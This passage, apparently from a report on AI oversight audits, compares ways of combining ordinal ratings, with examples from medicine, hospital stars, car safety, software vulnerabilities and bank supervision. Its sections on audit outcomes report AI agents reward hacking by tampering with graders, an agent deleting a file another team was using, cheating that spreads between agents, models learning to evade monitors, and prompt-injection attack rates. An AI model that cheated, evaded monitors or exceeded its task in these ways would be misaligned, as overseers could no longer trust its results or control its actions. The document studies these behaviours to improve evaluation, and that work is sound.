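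Adding the ratings can also make a prediction worse. Suppose Authority to stop correlates at 0.6 with the criterion, the other four dimensions correlate with it at 0.1 each, and every pair of dimensions correlates at 0.2. The sum again correlates at 0.33 with the criterion, which is nearly half lower than the correlation for Authority to stop alone.

Dawes describes a similar result in a study of bank lending. Forty-three loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% correctly on average, and weighted sums from regression classified about 78% of new cases correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was correct 80% of the time. Picking the best of several ratios after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy, so a fair comparison tests the single dimension on new cases too.

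### What equal weights rely on

Dawes says equal weighting of variables in different units is "nonsensical" unless they are standardised first. The plain totals in the invented audit (16, 15 and 13) aren't equally weighted in his sense, because dimensions on which systems differ more have more influence on the total. Competence varies less than Information across A, B and C, so after standardising, one level of Competence would count about 1.7 times as much as one level of Information. Three systems are far too few to standardise on, so the auditor would need the spread of ratings in a larger population.

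For the total to predict outcomes, a higher score on each dimension must also go with better outcomes, whatever the scores on the other dimensions. For example, more information must go with more errors stopped, both for overseers who can stop the system and for those who can't, though the relationship may be weaker in one group. Dawes relies on experts to identify the direction of each relationship correctly. An auditor can usually do this for the dimensions of oversight, but not always. For instance, too much information could slow an overseer down.

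An equal-weight sum predicted the value of the ellipses well, with a correlation of 0.97, even though the dimensions interacted. The true value was the sum of three products: size times shape, size times greyness, and shape times greyness. This partly answers the worry that information is worth less without authority. But a sum can have a high average correlation and still be far off at the extremes. With values from 0 to 4, an ellipse with 4, 4 and 0 has the same sum as one with 3, 3 and 2, but the formula gives them 16 and 21. A sum would go wrong in a case like A, which has a 1 for Authority to stop.

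The choice of weights matters more when dimensions are negatively correlated. If two standardised dimensions are uncorrelated, a total that gives double weight to the first correlates at 0.80 with a total that gives double weight to the second. If the −0.87 correlation between Information and Authority to stop held in general, two such totals would correlate at about −0.2, so whoever sets the weights would have to get them right.

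The remaining condition is a measured outcome, but Dawes sometimes endorsed equal weights without one. He suggests them for predicting things like a student's eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody knows how to measure. He also praises how Denver's police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Officials couldn't agree how to weigh stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. According to a footnote, only eight bullets were undominated on stopping power and harm, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The sum helped people agree, but nobody tested whether it predicted anything. An issuer without a measured outcome can cite Dawes for the view that equal weights are a sensible guess, but his correlations come from studies with measured outcomes.

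Dawes's most popular example also shows why the outcome must be measured independently of the score. He predicted how happy couples were from how often they had sex minus how often they argued. In one set of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex, and only two of the 30 happy ones did. When 27 people in Oregon rated their happiness, their ratings correlated 0.40 with this score. The correlation was 0.81 in a Texas study of 28 couples, perhaps because those couples rated their happiness after weeks of counting. Seeing a tally can also change the relationship itself, as one woman decided to get divorced after looking at hers. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) therefore advises asking couples about their relationship before they start counting.

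### Twenty-five quality scores for the same trials

In medicine, many researchers who combine the results of several clinical trials once rated each trial's quality on scales that award points for good methods and add them up. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues applied 25 such scales to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer type of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, with an older one. For each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and calculated how well the newer type worked in each group.

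With six scales, the newer heparin was no better than the old one in the trials rated good but clearly better in those rated poor. A reader using one of these scales would conclude that bad methods had created the apparent benefit. With seven other scales, the trials rated good showed a benefit and those rated poor didn't, which suggests the opposite. With the remaining 12 scales, good and poor trials gave similar results. In the trials rated good, the clot risk with the newer heparin was between 63% and 90% of the risk with the old one, depending on the scale.

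The totals were not significantly related to the size of the benefit, but one component was. In trials where the people who checked for clots knew which drug a patient had received, the benefit looked 35% larger on average (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). With only 17 trials, chance probably explains some of the disagreement between the scales. But a reader who saw only one scale's totals could not have known that another scale reversed the conclusion.

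Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, came to advise against such totals. "Do not use quality scales" is the first of seven principles in *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*. An archived version of Cochrane's handbook also "emphatically discouraged" scales that produce a summary score. In 2008, *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* found that 41 of 50 groups recommended rating components separately, while nine still recommended a scale.

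In the current handbook's chapter on trials, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) describe five domains, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and how it handled missing data. Reviewers answer factual questions about each domain and judge the risk of bias as low, high or raising some concerns. The overall judgement is normally the least favourable of the five, not a sum of points. Reviewers may depart from this rule if they give reasons, and they report the separate judgements with written justifications.

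### Same coma score, different patients

The Glasgow Coma Scale total can be tested against a much clearer criterion, whether the patient dies. Doctors use the scale to describe how conscious a patient is after an injury. They rate eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then add the ratings to get a total from 3 to 15. Hospitals record deaths, so researchers can test the total on very large numbers of people.

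In *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score*, Healey and colleagues (2003) tested how well the total predicts death, using data on 204,181 patients from the American National Trauma Data Bank. The scale's three ratings have 120 possible combinations but only 13 possible totals. A total of 9 alone covers 18 combinations. Relias Media's commentary on the study, *Glasgow*, reports that combinations with the same total often had very different death rates. Healey and colleagues concluded that the movement rating alone is a better predictor than the total.

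*Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* suggests that the scale's one-point steps are unequal. Among patients whose worst injury was to the head, 63.5% of those with no response on any component died, compared with 53.8% of those on the first step of movement and 34.8% of those on the first step of eye opening. These groups may also have differed in other ways. The study concludes that the scale can reliably separate only three broad classes of injury, and that readers should treat death rates for individual totals with "extreme caution".

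Other studies report more favorable results for the total. *Validation of the Simplified Motor Score* compared how well the total and a three-level rating of movement predicted four outcomes, including death and brain surgery, in 21,170 patients. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who had the outcome got a worse score than one who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for the full scale and its components, and from 0.71 to 0.89 for the three-level rating. The full scale was a little better, with a median difference of 5%, which the researchers describe as similar performance.

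It isn't settled which component predicts outcomes best. *Association of Japan Coma Scale score on hospital arrival with in-hospital mortality* found that eye opening predicted death most strongly; the odds of dying were 2.55 times as high for each point lost. But eye opening has only four levels, so each point covers more of the range than a point on a six-level scale, and comparing the components point by point favours it. *Those who speak survive* reports that several earlier studies found movement alone clinically equivalent to the total.

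The coma scale's total predicts death, but it adds little to the best single rating and hides differences that matter for the individual patient. Doctors can show these differences by writing out the three ratings, for example as E1 V1 M2, which takes up hardly more space than the total of 4.

*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* suggests that doctors who counsel families should not treat either the total or the movement rating alone as a reliable predictor of death. This is a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. One problem it lists is self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors give up sooner on patients with low scores, more of those patients die, so the deaths are partly a result of the score and make it look more predictive than it is.

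### What could an AI audit predict?

The simplest outcome to check an AI audit against is a count of incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. Nobody has verified the events, and an AI model categorized them, rating about 79% as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe.

A count of reported incidents doesn't include how often people used each system without trouble, so a popular product will collect more reports than an obscure one of the same quality. The audited company also influences how many incidents come to light. A company with a 4 for Record keeping can document errors that a company with a 1 never notices. Companies with good oversight could then record more incidents, and a validation study would find that higher totals predict more incidents. To use incidents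 as a criterion, an auditor would need to know how much each system is used, and every company would need to have the same duty to report.

Later findings by independent reviewers avoid some of these problems. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from an exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. The tests included jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards. Each company tested a competitor's models rather than its own, although both had commercial interests in the result. An exercise with only two companies can't validate a total, but a standing programme with many participants might.

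The reviewers would have to work without knowing the totals. A reviewer who knows that a company scored badly may search it more thoroughly and find more faults, which would seem to confirm the score. Dawes describes a similar case, in which a waiter expects a table to tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets the small tip he predicted.

### Cheating rates by model

The most precise candidate outcome is misbehaviour measured under controlled conditions. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that grades it. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan publishes the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios.

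| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table shows nine of the 20 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the figures for models including Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that one agent, asked to free up storage, deleted a large file another team was still using.

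These rates are useful as a criterion because Gray Swan obtained them without relying on the companies' own ratings, tests every model the same way, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself. Someone who had rated models before the tests could check those ratings against the rates.

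These rates can't validate a total that describes a whole company, such as a score for its safety policies. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026, and their rates are 18.6% and 8.0%. Google's policies can hardly have changed much in six days, so one company score can't account for both rates. An index maker could represent Google by its newest model, its most widely used model or an average. These choices would give very different results, and someone who chose after seeing the rates could make a total look more accurate than it is.

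The 20 models also come from too few companies to test reliably whether the total predicts outcomes. If an analyst averages the outcomes of each company's models for eight companies and finds a correlation of 0.7 between those averages and the companies' totals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.94. Eight companies are also too few to show that the total predicts outcomes better than its best single dimension. Rating the same companies every year helps less than it seems to, because a company's scores and behaviour tend to persist.

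The rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Rates can also differ considerably between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% for Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model, and the next lowest was 39%. The wording of the prompt can change the rate too. A table in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows a cheating rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

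Test conditions may also differ from normal use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs its agents in teams therefore can't use a cheating rate measured on single agents to predict how they will behave.

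Cheating is only one kind of misbehaviour. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on this test, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. A company total that predicted cheating well might predict resistance to these attacks badly. Combining the cheating and attack success rates into one criterion would only raise the same problem of how to add up different measures.

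### Disasters too rare to count

Many safety audits are meant to prevent events that are very rare or have never happened. Suppose badly overseen systems cause a disaster once in 1,000 years of operation and well overseen ones once in 10,000. A researcher who follows 100 systems of each kind for ten years can expect one disaster in the first group and 0.1 in the second. There is a one in three chance that neither group has a disaster, and then the researcher has nothing to compare. To expect ten disasters in the badly overseen group, the researcher would have to follow 1,000 such systems for ten years, and by then the technology would be very different.

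Auditors can count smaller failures instead, as the firm with the planted errors does. This is a sensible start, but it assumes that the same qualities prevent small and large failures. A's overseer can handle most everyday errors by reporting them, because someone else has enough time to act. A may well stop more planted errors than B, and the study would then support A's higher total. The dangerous case is when the person with authority can't be reached or doesn't want to shut down a profitable system. Ordinary errors would seldom test this case. The firm can stage it, and should report the result separately because an average over 50 errors would hide it.

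### When companies work to the score

A total that predicts outcomes well may stop doing so after it is published. Suppose that at first only careful companies keep perfect records, so a 4 for Record keeping tends to indicate good overall oversight. Once buyers look at the total, a careless company can buy logging software to gain a point. In the invented audit, this would raise A from 16 to 17, even though A's overseer still couldn't stop the system.

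Companies that work to raise their scores can still improve oversight, for example by installing a stop button. But a plain sum counts every point equally, so companies have a reason to earn the easiest points first. Ratings that are only signs of a careful company lose their predictive value fastest, because a company can produce those signs without being careful.

AI models can adapt to tests as well. NIST, the American standards institute, warns evaluators to think about loopholes in their tasks, since a model may have had chances to learn reward hacking in training. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models learn to evade monitors. If so, the measured cheating rate could fall while the cheating continues, and an audit total that predicted that rate would be predicting how well models hide their cheating. Keeping test items private makes it harder for models to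 adapt but doesn't rule it out, since a model may recognise the kind of test without having seen the items.

An issuer who justifies a total by its predictions has to keep testing it on ratings and outcomes collected after publication. If the correlation drops, the issuer should check each dimension separately, because an easy-to-raise rating that everyone has learned to raise can weaken the total's correlation with outcomes even when the other ratings still predict them.

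## Reaching one verdict without adding: minimums, gates and decision tables

A regulator has to let a system onto the market or keep it off, even if nobody can justify adding up its ratings. Several rules produce a single verdict from the order of the levels alone. An auditor who uses them doesn't need to know how far apart the levels are, but does have to decide which weaknesses are unacceptable.

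B dominates C, so B's verdict is at least as good as C's under any rule where a higher rating never worsens the verdict. A's verdict depends on which rule is used.

### The lowest rating

The simplest rule gives each system its lowest rating, so A gets 1, B gets 3 and C gets 2. If the regulator requires a 3, only B passes. Relabelling the ratings doesn't change the ranking, as long as the five dimensions share a common scale. The rule also treats every dimension as necessary, because a 4 on one dimension can never make up for a 1 on another.

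Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, show when it makes sense to use the lowest score as the verdict. They advise companies on which AI products to build. A product will succeed only if customers want it, engineers can build it, the right data exist and a model can be accurate enough. Since each condition is necessary, the weakest one caps the product's overall likelihood of success. One candidate at Compass, an American property brokerage, would have predicted how long a home would take to sell at a given asking price. It rated High on engineering but Low on data, because records of past sales couldn't isolate the effect of a different price, so its overall rating could be no higher than Low.

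Provost and Ipeirotis don't use this rule for a product's value, because a product can be worth building for its direct profit even if it opens up few other opportunities. They helped make the decisions at Compass and describe them with hindsight, so the examples illustrate the rule but don't test it.

Four of the five dimensions in the invented audit resemble the conditions for a product's success. To stop an error, an overseer has to see it, recognise it, have the power to act and have enough time. Record keeping is different, because an overseer can stop an error that nobody records. An auditor who wants to know whether overseers can prevent harm could therefore take the minimum of the other four and judge Record keeping separately. The minimums for A, B and C would stay the same, but a system with four 4s and a 1 for Record keeping would rise from 1 to 4.

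A system with one 1 and four 4s has the same minimum as a system with five 1s. An auditor can separate them by comparing their second-lowest ratings, then their third-lowest, and so on until the ratings differ. This comparison still requires a common scale.

### Gates

A gate is a required level on one dimension that no rating elsewhere can make up for. Suppose the regulator sets a gate at level 2 on "Authority to stop". B and C pass with a 3 each, and A fails with a 1.

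Unlike the minimum, a gate doesn't require a common scale. The gate at level 2 is defined by a written description (the overseer may at least set aside a single output), so renumbering the levels doesn't change which systems pass.

One set of gates gives only a pass or a fail. To assign a grade, the auditor can write a set of gates for each grade and award the highest grade whose gates the system passes.

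| Grade | Information | Competence | Authority to stop | Time to act | Record keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With these gates, B is Good. C's 2 for Information limits it to Acceptable, and A's 1 for Authority to stop makes it fail. The minimum is the special case in which grade 3 requires a 3 on every dimension, grade 2 requires a 2 on every dimension, and so on. Writing the gates separately lets the auditor require a lower score for Record keeping than for Authority to stop.

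### A cap on hospital stars

A cap is milder than a gate because it limits the overall grade of a system with a serious weakness instead of failing the system. The American government added a cap to its hospital ratings in 2026, after using a weighted average for years.

*Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) explains how CMS, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, turns 52 measures into a rating of one to five stars. CMS first rescales the measures to make them comparable and sorts them into five groups. Mortality, Safety of Care, Readmission and Patient Experience each have a weight of 22%, and Timely and Effective Care has 12%. A hospital's score in a group is the average of its measures there, and its summary score is the weighted average of its group scores. A computer program then sorts the summary scores of hospitals that report on a similar number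 of groups into five clusters, one for each star rating.

Because Safety of Care and Patient Experience have equal weights, a hospital can offset a point lost on safety by gaining a point on patient experience. Hospitals could therefore earn five stars with safety scores among the worst in the country. Under the new rule, a hospital that reports at least three safety measures and scores in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars.

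The cap changed very little. CMS rated 3,203 hospitals in April 2026 and capped 15 of them. TechTarget's *385 hospitals get top marks in CMS' 2026 Hospital Star Ratings drop* (2026) reports 385 with five stars, so without the cap there would have been 400. Good scores elsewhere can still raise a hospital with poor safety from one star to four.

When CMS (2025) adopted the cap, it also announced a stricter rule. From 2027, hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety will automatically lose one star, unless they have only one. This rule doesn't assume that the stars are equally spaced, because it works like a small table in which five becomes four, four becomes three, and so on. CMS does have to defend each entry, for example that a four-star hospital with poor safety belongs with the three-star hospitals.

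Both rules have a loophole that exempts a hospital reporting only two safety measures. If it reports none, the method increases the weights of the other groups, so safety doesn't affect its star rating. An auditor who sets a cap should say what happens when evidence is missing. One option is to apply the cap until the evidence arrives.

A cap also leaves other weaknesses in the grade it limits. In the invented audit, no total is justified, but the auditor could cap the median rating, which is 4 for A and 3 for B and C. If a rating below 2 for Authority to stop limits the overall grade to 2, A drops from first place to last. But the median can still hide other weak ratings.

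### Decision tables

A gate at level 2 of Authority to stop fails A even though its overseer has plenty of time. That may be too strict, because somebody with more power may have time to act on a report. A decision table can allow for this because it gives a verdict for each combination of levels. The table below is for systems that score at least 2 on both Information and Competence.

| Authority to stop | Time to act 0–1 | Time to act 2–3 | Time to act 4 |
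|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1 | Fail | Fail | Conditional |
| 2–3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Conditional | Pass | Pass |

B and C pass. A gets a conditional verdict, and the condition could be proof that someone with the power to stop the system is always on call. In this table, extra time makes up for weak authority in only one place, whereas in a sum it would do so everywhere.

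The table requires no assumptions about the size of the steps between ratings and no common scale across dimensions, but somebody has to justify all twelve entries. The auditor should also check that no verdict gets worse as a rating rises. Here the verdicts never get worse from left to right or from top to bottom.

A decision table quickly becomes too large to justify entry by entry. Five dimensions with five levels each give 3,125 combinations. The table above has only twelve entries because it groups some levels, uses gates for Information and Competence, and leaves out Record keeping. Grouping loses detail. For example, the table treats an overseer who can set aside one output the same as one who can stop the whole system with a colleague's agreement.

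### Why car makers stopped multiplying

Car makers have replaced a numerical score with a decision table. Their engineers list the ways a part could fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, on three dimensions: severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how likely the manufacturer's checks are to miss it). For decades, engineers multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and often dealt with the highest numbers first.

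Suppose one failure has ratings of 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another has 3, 6 and 4. The risk priority numbers are

9 × 2 × 3 = 54 and 3 × 6 × 4 = 72.

The second failure gets priority, even though severities of 9 and 10 are for failures that endanger people or break regulations, while a 3 might be an annoying rattle. The first failure ranks lower because its low occurrence and good detection offset its severity.

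Multiplying the ratings has the same problem as adding them, because the result still depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. If the top two severity levels were numbered 13 and 14 instead of 9 and 10, the first failure would score 78 and rank above the second.

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an action priority. A table assigns High, Medium or Low to every combination of the three ratings, with the most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a High, the engineers have to improve their prevention or detection controls, or explain in writing why the existing ones are adequate.

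The two methods can disagree. A failure rated 9, 2 and 7 has a risk priority number of 126 and a High action priority, while one rated 3, 7 and 7 has a larger number, 147, but a Low priority. The table doesn't reverse every questionable ranking. It gives a Low to both failures in the first example, because even a dangerous failure gets a Low if it is rare enough and the checks are good enough. A company that wants to examine every dangerous failure needs a separate gate on severity.

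### From scores to decisions in software security

People who fix security flaws in software have a similar dispute. Many rank flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Analysts choose a named level on each of several dimensions, such as how an attacker can reach the software and how much confidential information could leak. Version 3.1 converts each level to a number, such as 0.22 for a low loss of confidentiality and 0.56 for a high one, and combines the numbers with a formula.

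Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected in 2018 that nobody had justified this formula, which does arithmetic on ordinal levels. They also objected that people use the basic score to decide what to fix first, although it describes the severity of a flaw and not the risk to their own organisation. Two flaws with the same technical properties get the same basic score even if criminals are already exploiting one of them. CVSS has optional ratings for such information, but many users look only at the basic score.

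In 2019, the institute proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. A tree works like a decision table, except that the analyst answers the questions one at a time. The American cybersecurity agency CISA published its own version in 2022, with four questions:

- Is anybody exploiting the flaw? The answers are no, that a working method is public, or that attacks are under way.
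- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
- How much harm would follow for the organisation's mission and for the public (low, medium or high)?

The answers can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 ways, and each combination leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing so while watching it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, with attention from managers. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

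The method is "stakeholder-specific" because it gives the company that writes the software and the hospital that runs it separate trees for their different decisions. An AI audit could also apply different trees to the same five ratings, so a regulator might fail A while a buyer with an engineer on call accepts it.

SSVC doesn't provide the fine ranking that CVSS seems to. If 500 flaws all lead to "Track", an organisation still has to choose where to start. The quality of SSVC's tree also depends on the reasons for its 36 entries. But a security team can look up the entry behind a decision and dispute it, which is hard to do with a CVSS coefficient of 0.56.

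The organisation behind CVSS has moved partly in the same direction. For version 4.0, published in 2023, it grouped the possible combinations of levels into 270 sets and had experts judge which were more severe. The scores are now based on those comparisons, though they are still numbers from 0 to 10.

### Written judgement in bank supervision

An auditor can also reach a verdict without a mechanical rule, by choosing the grade whose written definition best fits the evidence and giving reasons. American bank examiners have worked this way for decades. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (together known as CAMELS), and give the bank an overall rating on the same scale.

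Under the rules published by the Federal Reserve (1996), the overall rating, called the composite, usually stays close to the component ratings but is not their arithmetic average. Examiners may give some components more weight depending on the bank's situation, and may consider anything else that bears significantly on its soundness. An older guide for bankers, *Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, explains why management and asset quality may get more weight. Weak management can affect every part of a bank, and bad assets can cause problems elsewhere.

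Suppose a bank has a 4 for Management and a 2 for everything else. The average is 2.3. An examiner could still assign a composite of 3, on the grounds that the managers are taking risks that haven't yet shown up in the accounts.

Such freedom can let one component dominate. The supervisors' analysis of their ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that Management influenced the composite most, particularly in recent years. The FFIEC, the council that sets common standards for bank examiners, therefore proposed the first major revision in 30 years. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would remove an instruction to give Management "special consideration". A Management rating of 3 or worse would generally require weaknesses that create material financial risk. The proposed text also drops the sentence about the arithmetic average but still lets examiners weigh the components differently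 from bank to bank.

The FFIEC also asked whether examiners should have to give extra reasons when a single component largely determines the composite. An audit with a gate on Authority to stop needs no extra reasons, because its rules already say that failing this dimension decides the verdict. Auditors who rely on written judgement instead have to consider in each case whether one dimension should decide it.

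Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, which supervises national banks, had a different complaint about the proposal. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) quotes him as saying that "each component must provide distinct, incremental value". In his view, the Management rating has often reflected faults already counted elsewhere. An AI audit can also count a fault twice if missing logs lower both the Information and Record keeping ratings and the auditor treats the two low ratings as separate reasons for a bad grade.

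Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that the revision goes too far, because less scrutiny of management would make supervisors miss clear signs of future trouble. The proposal itself cites research in which the existing ratings were more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone. That supports keeping examiners' judgement in the system, though it doesn't show which component deserves the most weight.

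On 4 December 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced the final revisions, which keep the basic structure, and recommended that the supervisors adopt them. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the OCC's examiners will use the earlier system until the OCC adopts its own revisions.

The ban on averaging applied to the composite, not to every use of the ratings. An undated *FDIC small bank rule* describes a formula for deposit insurance fees that combined a weighted average of the component ratings with financial ratios. An insurer can test such a formula against its losses from failed banks, but an examiner deciding whether one bank needs intervention has no comparable test.

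In the invented audit, a written judgement on A might read: "Inadequate. The overseer would notice an error but could not stop it, and nobody has shown that the person who can stop it is always available." The company can see from these reasons what would change the verdict. But Dawes found that experts combine information badly, so the auditor needs a safeguard against inconsistency, such as a second auditor who grades the same evidence without seeing the first grade. If the two auditors often disagree, the definitions of the grades need rewriting.

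### Gates first, scores afterwards

A buyer with several acceptable systems still has to choose one. After the comparison of ten AI platforms at a global bank, in which a halo effect may have shaped the scores, Ali and colleagues proposed a procedure that combines gates with scores. It has four layers:

- Capability covers the nine dimensions that the bank's panel rated, such as planning and memory.
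- Execution reliability covers how consistently a platform completes its tasks.
- Governance consists of gates.
- Business value is what the platform gains or costs the bank in use.

The buyer applies the governance gates first and rejects any platform that fails one, because no amount of capability should make up for a failed control. Ali and colleagues list six gates: a platform must act only within its permissions, keep a complete record of its actions, resist instructions hidden in the material it reads, keep data where the law requires, follow the rules on human approval, and reach a minimum reliability.

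The buyer then runs the remaining platforms many times on the same tasks. One measure is how often several runs in a row all succeed. A platform that completes a task in 95% of runs will complete it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Another measure is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. These measures are counts and amounts of money, so differences between platforms have a definite size, unlike differences in ratings.

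The capability ratings remain ordinal. Ali and colleagues recommend taking the median of the raters' scores on each dimension, but they then rescale the medians to run from 0 to 1, weight them and add them up. The buyer picks the platform with the highest total among those that meet limits on cost and delay. These gates remove platforms with unacceptable weaknesses, but adding the remaining ratings still needs a justification, such as tested trade-offs or a proven link with outcomes. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that summing ratings as if they were equally spaced is a threat to their earlier results.

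Gates can make trade-offs easier to state, because the buyer no longer has to consider a platform that is excellent in other respects but has no access controls. They can also make a total unnecessary, as in the invented audit, where B dominates C once a gate removes A. If no remaining system dominates the others, the buyer can ask which differences between them matter for its work.

The last layer is a trial in real use. The buyer adds up the value of time saved, errors avoided and extra revenue, then subtracts the costs of computing, tools and human oversight and the expected losses from mistakes. Adding these items is justified because they are all measured in money, although the expected losses may be little better than a guess.

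Nobody has yet tested the full procedure. The original comparison covered only capability, so even the top-ranked platform might have failed a gate. Ali and colleagues also propose repeating the tests whenever a platform's version changes.

### When one wrong rating decides the verdict

When ratings are added, an auditor's errors partly cancel out. With a minimum or a set of gates, one rating that is too low can decide the verdict, even if all the others are correct.

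Suppose five dimensions all have a true score of 3, and each has an independent 10% chance of being rated too low. The chance that none is rated too low is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the minimum is too low about 41% of the time. With ten dimensions, it is too low about 65% of the time. Errors in the other direction do almost nothing to offset this. Even if each dimension also has a 10% chance of being rated too high, the minimum rises only when all five are rated too high, which happens once in 100,000 audits.

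Rating errors are most likely to make the minimum too low for systems with several ratings tied for lowest. If the true levels are those in the invented audit and no error is larger than one level, the minimum comes out too low 41% of the time for B, the most balanced system. This happens 19% of the time for C, whose minimum depends on two ratings, and 10% of the time for A.

These figures assume independent errors. If a strict auditor underrated all five dimensions in the same audits, B's minimum would be too low in only 10% of audits, but the other ratings in those audits would be wrong too. The example doesn't show how often real auditors make mistakes. An auditing firm can estimate that by having two people rate the same systems separately.

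The best remedy is to re-examine the dimension that decides the verdict. Suppose a second auditor, who also has a 10% chance of rating too low, independently checks every rating below 3, and a low rating counts only if both auditors agree. Each dimension is then wrongly rated low 1% of the time, and the minimum of five dimensions is wrongly low 5% of the time. This adds little work, because the second auditor checks on average only one dimension in every two audits.

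But requiring agreement makes the opposite mistake more likely. If a dimension is truly a 2 and each auditor has a 10% chance of rating it a 3, a single auditor misses the weakness 10% of the time. If both must agree that the weakness exists, they miss it 19% of the time. For a safety gate, this may be the worse error, so when the auditors disagree, they should look for more evidence instead of taking the higher rating. Provost and Ipeirotis likewise treat divergent scores as a reason to make the underlying assumptions explicit instead of averaging the differences away as noise. For Authority to stop, the auditors could ask the overseer to halt the system and watch what happens.

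Another objection to the minimum is that it ignores improvement in other dimensions. If C raises Information from 2 to 4, its minimum stays at 2 because of Time to act, so the company gets no credit for paying for better monitoring. Comparing the second-lowest ratings as well solves this, since C's would rise from 2 to 3. The objection is weaker if the dimensions are all necessary. More information may then prevent few errors until the overseer also has time to use it, so the minimum correctly points to Time to act as the dimension to improve next.

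### Defending a threshold

With a gate, improvement changes the verdict only when it moves a system across the threshold. Two systems that hardly differ can get different verdicts if they fall on either side of it, so the choice of threshold needs its own justification.

The bank supervisors' proposal had a clear rationale, but its usual threshold for a poor Management rating, "material financial risk", was unclear. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that the phrase's legal ambiguity would cause problems. Two examiners can agree on every fact about a bank and still disagree about whether it meets such a threshold.

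The cutoff for hospitals is precise but relative, so some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter for safety, even if every hospital becomes much safer. A hospital that improves can fall into that group if the others improve faster. This suits a rating meant to help patients choose between hospitals, but it suits a regulator less well, because being safer than most competitors doesn't make a system safe enough. TechTarget also reports that the association America's Essential Hospitals objects to blanket rules, which it argues could hurt hospitals that treat many high-risk patients. It wants CMS to adjust for patients' risks.

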